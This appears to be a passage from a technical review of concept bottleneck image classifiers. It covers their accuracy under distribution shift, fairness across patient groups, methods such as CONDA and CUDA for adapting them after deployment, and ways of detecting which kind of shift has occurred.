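| X-rays: race | 87.8% → 71.4% | 86.8% → 69.2% | 84.0% → 79.0% |
| X-rays: standing or lying | 99.3% → 17.0% | 98.0% → 24.3% | 95.7% → 45.3% |
| X-rays: image collection | 99.6% → 6.8% | 98.4% → 14.9% | 91.6% → 52.3% |
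| Skin: sex | 86.0% → 69.7% | 83.0% → 69.3% | 84.0% → 79.7% |
| Skin: age | 92.7% → 60.7% | 91.3% → 61.0% | 88.0% → 67.7% |
| Skin: colour | 90.8% → 65.8% | 86.9% → 78.9% | 89.2% → 75.8% |
| Skin: place on the body | 90.2% → 37.2% | 88.0% → 39.3% | 80.7% → 58.8% |
| Skin: hospital | 100.0% → 27.1% | 100.0% → 8.6% | 88.2% → 77.5% |

KnoBo beat the probe after every reversal, so a bank of medical concepts can make a model less dependent on who the patient is, but some dependence remained. On X-rays, KnoBo's accuracy was still below the 50% expected from random guessing when age or position reversed, which suggests that these traits still outweighed the signs of disease.

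The bottleneck itself may account for only part of KnoBo's gain over the probe. Yang and colleagues also trained an ordinary network on the data used for the concept detectors and put a linear classifier on top. Averaged over the five X-ray reversals, the probe scored 30.7%, this network 55.1% and KnoBo 58.8%, so most of the gain on X-rays seems to have come from learning medical findings. The bottleneck added more on skin images, where the averages were 52.1%, 59.1% and 70.5% respectively. A post-hoc model with KnoBo's concept names and a side channel did no better than the probe on X-rays (30.6%), although its detectors also differed from KnoBo's.

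These reversals are deliberately extreme, like the swapped Waterbirds. Yang and colleagues also report only the average over both classes, so it is unclear whether, for example, accuracy fell more for men or for women.

In *SkinCon*, Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) report results by skin tone. They built a post-hoc bottleneck with 22 dermatological concepts on an existing skin-lesion network, then tested the bottleneck and the original network on a separate image collection. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

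| Skin tone | Test images | Original network | Post-hoc bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 208 | 0.649 | 0.643 |
| Olive and light brown | 241 | 0.632 | 0.727 |
| Dark brown and black | 207 | 0.528 | 0.542 |

Both models performed close to chance on the darkest skin, so the concept layer did not cause or fix the weakness. Dark skin was also the rarest of the three skin-tone groups in the annotated source collection, with 467 images against 1,738 of light skin. But Daneshjou and colleagues do not give source results by skin tone, so the share of the gap caused by the shift is unknown.

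The head's fixed constant can also cause harm that does not show up in AUC. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) tested linear classifiers on frozen backbones, without concepts. Within a single hospital, race groups did not differ significantly in AUC on chest x-rays, but they differed in false alarms at the shared decision threshold. A bottleneck with a linear head also has a fixed threshold, so it could treat groups unequally in the same way, though the study did not test one.

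*Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) examined gender bias without a distribution shift, using photographs of people performing 200 actions. It measured how much more the predicted actions revealed about a person's gender than the true actions would, after adjusting for the model's errors. This excess was 8.19% for a label-free bottleneck and 8.68% for a classifier without concepts. Most of the concepts were objects or places, such as "kettle" and "beach", so leaving people out of the concept bank did little to hide gender.

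When Tong and colleagues deleted gendered concepts and retrained the head, gender leaked back through other concepts, so they had to delete concepts at test time without retraining. In the other experiments, that step badly hurt accuracy on waterbirds. Hiding a trait may therefore require a different procedure from making predictions accurate for every group.

### Finding affected groups without group labels

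All these comparisons require someone to know which groups to check. In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) search for them automatically. (Jinho Choi is not the Jihye Choi whose five-dataset results appear above.) They train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's embeddings of image patches. This network represents each embedding with a few active features out of many thousands. Each feature serves as a concept, and the patches where it is active show where the concept occurs in the image.

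The next step is to separate the concepts that define a class from those that merely accompany it. For each image, CLIP measures how well the picture matches the class name, first whole, then with the concept's region hidden, and then with only that region visible:

- Necessity = match of the whole image / match with the region hidden
- Sufficiency = match of the region alone / match of the whole image

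A concept's alignment score is the mean of its necessity and sufficiency, averaged over the images of the class. Suppose a photograph of a sea turtle matches its class name at 0.30. Hiding the shell lowers the match to 0.20, and the shell alone gives 0.27, so the shell's necessity is 1.5, its sufficiency 0.9 and its alignment 1.2. If hiding the beach gives 0.29 and the beach alone gives 0.18, the beach's alignment is about 0.8. Concepts well above the class's average alignment are target concepts, and the rest are context. A context concept that is unusually strong across the class's images is a bias concept. The beach is a bias concept for the leatherback turtle in ImageNet, since about 75% of that class's photographs show one.

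Choi and Lim then sort the test images of each class into four groups, according to whether the target and bias concepts are stronger or weaker than their training averages. They compared the accuracy of 34 ImageNet networks, none of them concept bottlenecks, and found the same order throughout:

1. Strong target, strong bias: a clearly visible turtle on a beach.
2. Strong target, weak bias: a clearly visible turtle under water.
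3. Weak target, strong bias: a half-hidden turtle on a beach.
4. Weak target, weak bias: a half-hidden turtle under water.

Accuracy was highest in the first group and lowest in the last. These networks therefore lost more accuracy when the object was not visible than when its usual surroundings were missing. The groups ranked in the same order on a collection of sketches.

The method also reliably finds known biases. For each known bias in Waterbirds and CelebA, the ten images it ranked highest all had the biased feature. On NICO++, a harder benchmark, 73% to 74% of the top-ranked images did, compared with 60% to 67% for the best earlier method.

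An engineer could sort images by the bottleneck's own concept scores instead, but that would miss any group whose distinguishing feature has no detector. ConceptScope uses a separate dictionary, so it might reveal such a group, unless CLIP also fails to capture the feature. For medical images, Choi and Lim advise retraining the dictionary on suitable data. ConceptScope needs no group labels, but it needs class labels to sort the images and check the answers, and images that arrive after deployment usually have no class labels.

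## Adapting the bank and the weights after deployment

When a frozen model fails on new images, an engineer can unfreeze one part at a time and see which change restores accuracy. This helps locate the cause but can mislead, because changing one part can make up for a fault in another.

In the cockatoo example, noise lowered the crest score by 0.7 and raised the neck score by 0.1. The total for "cockatoo" fell by 1.5 and the total for "egret" rose by 0.9, which flipped the label. If the noise moves every image's embedding in the same way, adding 1.5 to the head's constant for "cockatoo" and subtracting 0.9 from its constant for "egret" would restore every label, even though the head did not cause the error. The crest score would still be too low, so the explanation would still be wrong.

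Adaptation also gives the model new information, such as true or guessed labels for the target images. Some of the recovered accuracy may come from this information, and a model without concepts could have recovered that part too.

### How CONDA updates a model

Choi and colleagues designed CONDA to update the concept directions, the head and the list of concepts using unlabelled target images, while the backbone stays frozen. It takes the images in batches of 32 to 512 and goes through four steps for each batch:

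1. *Guess the labels.* The zero-shot classifier and the linear probe both classify each image, and the more confident answer becomes the pseudo-label. These two classifiers act as the model's teachers.
2. *Realign the concept directions.* CONDA moves the directions so that each class's concept scores look more as they did in the source data.
3. *Refit the head.* CONDA holds the directions still and changes the weights to make the model's predictions match the pseudo-labels. A penalty keeps the weights small and few.
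4. *Add concepts.* CONDA learns a few extra directions, five in most experiments, together with weights for them.

The updated model then labels the same batch and becomes the starting point for the next one.

Realignment doesn't need the source images, but it does need statistics that the engineer saved from them. For each class y, these are the mean μ_y and the covariance matrix Σ_y of the concept scores. The distance of a target image from class y is

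D_y(x) = (C φ(x) − μ_y)ᵀ Σ_y⁻¹ (C φ(x) − μ_y)

With a single concept, this is the squared distance from the class's average score, measured in standard deviations. CONDA then minimises

average of log(D_own / D_other) + λ ‖C − C_s‖²

where D_own is the image's distance from its pseudo-labelled class and D_other is its average distance from the other classes. The last term penalises movement away from the original bank C_s, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

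The extra concepts add W̃ C̃ φ(x) + b̃ to the class totals, where C̃ holds the new directions, W̃ their weights and b̃ their constants. CONDA starts all three at random values and trains them on the pseudo-labels too. It penalises new directions that resemble one another or the old ones. It also rewards directions on which a group of images in the batch scores highly, since a person may see what those images have in common.

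### Accuracy before and after adaptation

The table gives accuracy on the target data in percent. The arrows run from the frozen model to the adapted one.

| Dataset | Measure | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Post-hoc | Label-free | Yeh and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Average | 66.7 | 84.1 | 82.6 → 84.4 | 81.2 → 84.6 | 89.8 → 85.1 |
| | Worst class | 55.0 | 71.4 | 68.6 → 72.7 | 69.0 → 72.9 | 78.3 → 76.1 |
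| CIFAR-100 | Average | 51.9 | 55.3 | 51.5 → 53.9 | 52.2 → 54.8 | 72.3 → 70.8 |
| | Worst class | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.8 → 2.6 | 6.3 → 6.0 | 30.6 → 28.4 |
| Waterbirds | Average | 61.1 | 54.1 | 32.0 → 60.7 | 46.2 → 62.7 | 45.0 → 61.1 |
| | Worst class | 42.5 | 44.7 | 27.8 → 43.0 | 35.3 → 44.0 | 38.7 → 41.9 |
| MetaShift | Average | 94.7 | 80.4 | 84.5 → 93.7 | 83.7 → 93.9 | 90.5 → 93.8 |
| | Worst class | 92.8 | 65.3 | 73.9 → 92.0 | 75.4 → 91.8 | 84.8 → 91.4 |
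| Tissue slides | Average | 84.6 | 93.7 | 89.7 → 91.2 | 91.8 → 93.2 | 95.0 → 92.5 |
| | Worst class | 76.1 | 89.5 | 86.0 → 89.0 | 87.2 → 89.0 | 93.1 → 91.1 |

The largest gain is on Waterbirds, where the post-hoc model rises from 32.0% to 60.7%. That is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the frozen model had scored 97.8% on the source.

In 14 of the 15 cases, the adapted model's average ends within 2.5 points of the better teacher's, wherever it started. The exception is Yeh and colleagues' method on CIFAR-100, which started 17 points above the better teacher and stayed well above it. On Waterbirds, the split between the classes also matches that of the zero-shot classifier, which scored 42.5% on its worse class and, judging from its average, about 80% on the other. The three adapted models scored 42% to 44% on one class and 78% to 81% on the other.

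CONDA therefore seems mainly to make a concept model copy its teachers. Choi and colleagues' stated aim was to match classifiers that don't use concepts, and by that standard the method succeeds. But an operator needs both teachers to run CONDA and could simply use their answers. Adaptation adds an explanation in terms of concepts, though the model being explained has learned to imitate a classifier that doesn't use them.

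Copying the teachers hurts the concept model when it is better than both of them. This was the case for Yeh and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the tissue slides, where adaptation lowered its average accuracy by 4.6, 1.5 and 2.5 points, respectively.

### Adapting with true labels

Choi and colleagues also ran CONDA on the post-hoc model with better labels. One version refined the probe's predictions by taking a vote among each image's nearest neighbours, including slightly altered copies of the images. Another used the true labels to give what they call an empirical upper bound.

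| Dataset | Frozen model, source | Ordinary pseudo-labels | Refined pseudo-labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 84.4% | 90.1% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.0% | 53.9% | 61.3% | 97.3% |
| Waterbirds | 97.8% | 60.7% | 62.8% | 95.4% |
| MetaShift | 97.9% | 93.7% | 94.1% | 100.0% |
| Tissue slides | 89.1% | 91.2% | 93.2% | 94.8% |

With true labels, the model reached 97.3% on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, although it had reached only 66.0% on clean ones. It is implausible that it learned to recognise a hundred kinds of object better through noise and blur than without them. CONDA fits the model to a batch's labels and then measures its accuracy on the same batch, so the model can score well by memorising the labels. Because each embedding has more numbers (768) than a CIFAR-100 batch has images (512), a linear classifier on the embeddings can generally fit any labels for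 one batch, including wrong ones. A bottleneck has less freedom, but moving its directions as well as its weights restores much of it.

The same procedure explains why the ordinary runs score so close to the teachers. If the model can nearly reproduce whatever labels it receives, it will score about 97% with true labels and about as well as its teachers with the teachers' labels. The gap between the last two columns therefore doesn't measure how much an operator could gain from better pseudo-labels on new images.

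A stricter test would make the model predict each image's label before using the true label to adapt. *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (Bang, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to adaptation without a concept layer. Its system can request true labels for selected images, but each label can improve only the predictions for later images. Running CONDA with true labels under the same rule would show how much of the new fit carries over to unseen images.

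### Which update helps with which shift

Choi and colleagues then ran the updates separately. On images with noise and other corruptions, realigning the concept directions helped most, and it gave higher accuracy alone than all the updates together. The same was true of the tissue slides. On Waterbirds and MetaShift, realignment had little effect. Refitting the head alone did about as well as the full method or better, and the added concepts also helped.

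The published paper's text names Yeh and colleagues' method as the model used in this experiment, but the figure's caption names the post-hoc model. The caption is more likely to be right, because the text describes improvements under corruption, whereas the full method lowered the accuracy of Yeh and colleagues' model on both CIFAR datasets and on the tissue slides.

On Waterbirds, the experiment suggests that outdated weights caused much of the failure. Changing only the weights, and keeping the concept names and directions, recovered about as much as changing everything. The pseudo-labels limited how much the new weights could recover.

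Further runs on Waterbirds showed that realigning directions can be harmful when the mix of concepts has changed. With a penalty λ below 1, which lets the directions move far, worst-class accuracy fell almost to zero. With λ at 10, it stayed near its level before adaptation. On images with impulse noise, a moderate λ of 0.1 worked best, while a λ of 10 restricted the directions too much to repair them.

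The formula for realignment gives a likely reason. Suppose a model has one concept, "water", with an average source score of +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds and a standard deviation of 1 for both. A waterbird on land correctly scores −0.8. Its distance from its own class is 3.24 and its distance from the other class is 0.04, so the log term is 4.4. Reversing the concept's direction would change the score to +0.8 and the log term to −4.4, a fall of 8.8. If the direction has length 1, reversing it also adds 4λ to the penalty. The reversal therefore lowers the total at λ = 1, where the penalty rises by 4, but not at λ = 10, where it rises by 40.

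The reversed detector would give this bird the right label with the old weights, but it would respond to land while still being named "water". Realignment is meant to return the scores within each class to their source values. This is appropriate for noise, which leaves the concepts unchanged, but under a concept-level shift, such as a waterbird's move onto land, the scores should change.

The idea of matching the update to the shift predates CONDA. Lee and colleagues found in 2023 that tuning a subset of a network's layers can work better than tuning all of them. Tuning the first layers suited changes in the input, and tuning the last layers suited changes in the output. Choi and colleagues compare their own results with these, treating the concept layer as the first of two layers and the head as the second. The comparison is loose because the concept layer comes after the entire backbone,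 and the layers that process pixels stay frozen.

*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the backbone of CLIP without concepts. Updating the normalisation layers, which rescale signals within the network, works well for corruptions but brings limited gains under more abstract shifts. No method in the comparison was best for every kind of shift.

### Learning the reversed correlation

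On Waterbirds, the refitted head used land concepts as evidence for "waterbird". Choi and colleagues present this as a success because the explanation now reflects the correlations in the target data. The explanation is accurate, but it describes a new shortcut. Every waterbird in the target data is on land, so a head can predict the labels by reversing the association it learned between background and class, without using any information about the birds themselves.

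In the water and webbed feet example, this amounts to changing the weight on water from 2 to −2 and leaving the weight on feet at 0.5. A waterbird on land now scores 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so the model classifies it correctly. A waterbird on water scores −2 + 0.5 = −1.5, so the model classifies it as a landbird. If the usual backgrounds returned, the adapted model would fail on them, just as the original failed on the swapped ones.

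Continued adaptation might correct this, because CONDA updates the model before it labels each batch, and both teachers do well on birds in their usual places. An operator who stopped adapting the model after the first shift would lose that protection. A batch with both kinds of background would be harder to adapt to, because no single weight on the background is right for all of its images. Choi and colleagues did not test a return to the source distribution or a mixed batch.

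The added concepts could in principle supply what the old bank lacked. Choi and colleagues automatically named the five new directions on Waterbirds, and three of the names were "feathers", "wings" and "beak". To name a direction, their method compares its scores on the target images with CLIP's scores for how well each candidate word matches the same images. It accepts the best word if the cosine similarity between the two lists of scores is above 0.8.

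This threshold is easier to pass than it sounds, because the method doesn't subtract the averages first. Suppose CLIP's scores for "beak" average 0.25 with a spread of 0.03, and the new direction's scores average 0.2 with a spread of 0.1. Even if the two lists have no correlation at all, their cosine is

(0.25 × 0.2) / √((0.25² + 0.03²) × (0.2² + 0.1²)) ≈ 0.89

So if a name passes, that is weak evidence that the direction detects beaks. A test on pictures with the beak hidden would be more convincing.

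The new concepts also raised accuracy only slightly where exact figures are available. Adding them to a post-hoc model with realigned directions and a refitted head raised average accuracy from 94.0% to 94.6% on MetaShift and from 81.9% to 82.3% on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of noise. Worst-class accuracy rose by just under two points on both. The new concepts mostly changed low-confidence predictions. On Waterbirds, gains stopped at five new concepts, while the directions matched their names best at four.

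### When the teachers are wrong

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) identifies unreliable self-supervision as the main difficulty for methods that adapt an off-the-shelf model during use. Choi and colleagues report a clear example. On the MetaShift target with heavy Gaussian noise, the zero-shot classifier scored 70.5%, down from 94.7% without the noise, and the probe scored 83.5%. Adaptation without new concepts then gave these averages, with worst-class accuracy in brackets:

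| Update | Post-hoc | Yeh and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% (85.0%) | 84.0% (71.2%) |
| Realigned directions | 62.0% (27.9%) | 83.4% (70.0%) |
| Refitted head | 71.3% (47.6%) | 74.9% (51.2%) |
| Both | 67.6% (39.8%) | 69.0% (40.0%) |

The frozen post-hoc model outperformed both teachers, and adapting it lowered its accuracy by more than 21 points. Refitting the head brought it close to the zero-shot classifier, whose worst-class accuracy was 46.0%. Realignment did the most damage to this model, although it had previously worked best on noise. The target had unfamiliar backgrounds as well as noise, so the test combined both kinds of shift. Wrong pseudo-labels pulled many images towards the wrong class's scores.

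Poor pseudo-labels spoil adaptation both as a remedy and as a test of what caused a failure. An engineer who looked only at the adapted accuracy would blame the failure on unfreezing these parts, which did no harm while frozen.

An independent trial of CONDA gave even more uneven results. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, ran it on nine shifts, of which these are five:

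| Shift | Zero-shot | Frozen post-hoc | CONDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, two classes | 59.3% | 53.1% | 70.2% |
| Waterbirds, 200 species | 1.9% | 29.0% | 0.8% |
| House numbers to handwritten digits | 13.2% | 21.3% | 9.8% |
| Handwritten digits to postal digits | 13.2% | 15.6% | 17.9% |
| Light to medium skin tones | 69.8% | 72.1% | 13.1% |

CONDA helped on the two-class task and failed badly on the 200-species task. The species result is weak evidence about the method, because the zero-shot teacher was almost certainly set up wrongly. The teacher scored 1.9%, while Zhang and colleagues measured 55.4% for a zero-shot classifier on ordinary bird photographs, and changed backgrounds alone are unlikely to explain that gap.

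The digit results suggest that the adapted model collapsed and gave every image the same label. Zeros make up 9.8% of the standard test set of handwritten digits (980 of 10,000 images) and 17.9% of the postal set (359 of 2,007). Both results were identical in every run. The skin result did not vary between runs either, so it may be another collapse, even though the zero-shot teacher was right about 70% of the time. Different settings might have prevented these failures, but an operator without target labels could not have used accuracy to choose them. The operator could still have noticed that every prediction was the same.

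### A few labels, or the source data

Labelling a few target images avoids the dependence on teachers. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses four or eight labelled images per class to rescale concept scores, without changing the detectors or the head.

For each class, they save the mean and standard deviation σ of every concept's scores on source images. They then append the saved mean to the list of new scores and compute the list's standard deviation. If this is at least τσ, the concept is confusing for that class, with τ set to 1.4 for skin and 1.1 for blood cells. Suppose a concept had a mean of 0.8 and a σ of 0.1, and four new images score 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4. The five numbers have a standard deviation of 0.17, which is above the threshold for both skin (0.14) and blood cells (0.11), so the concept is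 confusing.

If a concept is confusing for more than half of the classes, He and colleagues set its score to zero in every image. "Blue cytoplasm" can become this confusing when a new stain turns the cells pink. If a concept is confusing for fewer classes and its mean score used to be above 0.5 for one of them, they double its score. Multiplying a concept's score by a number has the same effect as multiplying all the head's weights on that concept, so this amounts to refitting the head with only three possible multipliers per concept (0, 1 or 2).

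They compared the method with fine-tuning, which updates the whole model on the same labelled images. The skin results use eight images per class and the blood-cell results four. Each cell gives source accuracy, then target accuracy:

| Task and backbone | Frozen | Rescaled | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, VGG16 | 75.3%, 65.7% | 74.4%, 70.4% | 61.4%, 69.7% |
| Skin, ResNet34 | 77.7%, 62.9% | 77.3%, 70.1% | 68.6%, 64.9% |
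| Blood cells, VGG16 | 99.7%, 75.1% | 99.5%, 76.1% | 96.2%, 86.9% |
| Blood cells, ResNet34 | 99.8%, 37.4% | 99.8%, 55.0% | 63.0%, 75.7% |

On the skin data, rescaling worked better than fine-tuning and hardly affected source accuracy. On the blood cell data, fine-tuning did much better on the target, but in one case it cut source accuracy from 99.8% to 63.0%. A laboratory may accept that loss if it will never see the old stain again, but not if it receives slides from several hospitals.

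The blood-cell results also show that rescaling is too weak for some shifts. Multiplying a concept's weight by 0, 1 or 2 can remove a misleading concept or strengthen a weak one, but it can't correct a detector that responds to the wrong thing or reverse the sign of a weight. Fine-tuning can do both, but it uses only class labels, so the concepts may stop matching their names while accuracy improves.

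Xu and colleagues' own method, CUDA, requires much more data. It retrains the whole network on source images with class and concept labels and on unlabelled target images. During training, a second network, the discriminator, learns to predict from an image's concept representation whether the image is from the source or the target. The main network learns to make this prediction difficult, so that source and target images have similar representations.

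Making the source and target domains perfectly similar would be the wrong goal if concepts really differ in frequency between them. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, 19% of source birds and 17% of target birds are mainly brown. CUDA therefore stops rewarding the main network for increasing the discriminator's error once that error reaches a threshold. Chance-level error is ln 2, or about 0.693. The threshold was 0.5 for the two-class bird task, which leaves some room for real differences. For the 200-species task it was 0.7, which is above chance level, so the allowance probably had little effect.

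Unlike Choi and colleagues, Xu and colleagues also measured whether the concepts were right on the target:

| Target | Concept accuracy, plain bottleneck → CUDA | Class accuracy, plain bottleneck → CUDA |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, two classes | 93.6% → 94.6% | 74.8% → 92.9% |
| Waterbirds, 200 species | 93.5% → 95.2% | 63.9% → 75.9% |

Class accuracy rose by 12 to 18 points and concept accuracy by less than 2. The bird detectors had apparently worked fairly well on the new backgrounds already, so most of the gain must come from something other than better concept detection. It could come from better use of the concepts, or from the side channel CUDA gets by representing each concept as a vector, as concept embedding models do. The results are not directly comparable with CONDA's 70.2%, because CONDA keeps the backbone frozen and uses neither source images nor concept labels.

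### Does a concept keep its name when its direction moves?

A concept's direction sometimes has to move to keep its meaning. If noise rotates the embeddings of all crested birds, a "crest" detector that rotates with them still detects crests, but a fixed one may not. In other cases, such as the reversed "water" detector, moving the direction destroys its meaning. We therefore can't tell from the distance a direction has moved whether it has kept its meaning.

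According to Schmalwasser and colleagues, a concept's name can carry over to changed images only if the probability that the concept is present in a given image stays the same. This usually holds for noise and new backgrounds, because a crest is still a crest in a grainy photograph. It would fail if, for example, a hospital began to use "enlarged" for smaller lymph nodes than before. Even when the word keeps its meaning, an adapted detector can still fail to match it.

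Measuring concept accuracy on target images, as Xu and colleagues did, directly checks whether concepts have kept their meaning, but it requires people to label concepts in some of those images. CONDA has no such check. Its penalty on movement makes a change of meaning less likely, and its automatic naming can propose a new word for a direction that has moved. But if the score for "crest" started rising when land appeared, the change would go unnoticed if label predictions improved.

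Other methods protect the names by limiting what can change. In *Tree of Concepts*, the concept detector keeps learning to reproduce assignments from a frozen decision tree, so a fixed definition anchors it. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) covers the case in which an engineer obtains more images with both concept and class labels. It approximates full retraining by a single correction to the old detector g:

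new g ≈ g − H⁻¹ × (sum of the loss gradients on the new images)

H, the matrix of second derivatives of the original training loss, describes how sharply that loss rises when the detector's parameters change. The correction is therefore small in directions that would worsen the fit to the old data. Because the loss compares the scores with true concept labels, the update pushes each detector to detect the concept it is named after.

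Adding a concept by name avoids having to name a learned direction afterwards. In *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model*, Du, Dou and colleagues (2026) train a second network that takes a concept's embedding and outputs the head's weights for that concept. An engineer can then add a concept without retraining the whole model, which reached good accuracy with unseen concepts after one pass of fine-tuning over the data. The weights still come from training data, so a new "webbed feet" concept may receive little weight if water predicts the class just as well in that data.

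### Finding out which shift has occurred

Since the wrong update can do harm, an operator needs to know what has changed. Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021), in *Failing Conceptually*, proposed an early method that uses the concept scores themselves. They compare each concept's outputs on source and target images with a statistical test, correct for the number of tests, and report a shift if any concept differs significantly. To rank the concepts, they divide each one's test statistic t by the sum for all of them:

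shift score of concept i = t_i / (t_1 + … + t_k)

If the statistics are 0.6 for "scale" and 0.1 for each of two other concepts, "scale" gets a shift score of 0.75.

They tried this on two sets of computer-drawn shapes. When the size of the shapes changed, the method detected the shift and ranked "scale" first. A test on the outputs of an ordinary shape classifier missed the shift, because a good shape classifier ignores size. These conditions were easy because the images were simple and the detectors recognised most concepts perfectly.

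More recent evidence suggests that concept signals can also follow real changes in photographs. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) tracked the contribution of parts of CLIP associated with particular concepts across photographs of cars from different years. These contributions rose and fell with the true share of yellow cars (correlation 0.85) and of convertibles (0.71).

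The operator still can't tell from a change in the scores which kind of shift has occurred. If the "scale" score falls, the shapes may be smaller, or blur may have impaired the detector. The detector needs repair only in the second case. The test can also miss a serious failure. When all the birds swapped backgrounds in the earlier example, the score distributions stayed identical while accuracy fell from 100% to 0%.

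A better test on the same scores would not solve that problem. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) explains that when the inputs keep their distribution and only their relation to the labels changes, detecting the change generally requires new labels. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) gives a method for the next step, which is to find a small set of features that account for the changed relation. "Concept shift" in that title is the statistical term for such a change, but the method's features could be a concept model's scores. In the swapped-background example, such a method should identify land and water.

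A modest sample of target images with human labels for both concepts and classes would be enough to tell most of the cases apart. If the concept scores disagree with the human labels, the detectors need repair. If the scores are right but the predicted classes are wrong, the engineer can refit the head on part of the sample and test it on the rest. If no refit works on a sample that includes both old and new combinations, the bank probably lacks a concept. The sample must be large enough to include the rare combinations, since a few dozen random photographs may contain no waterbird on land.
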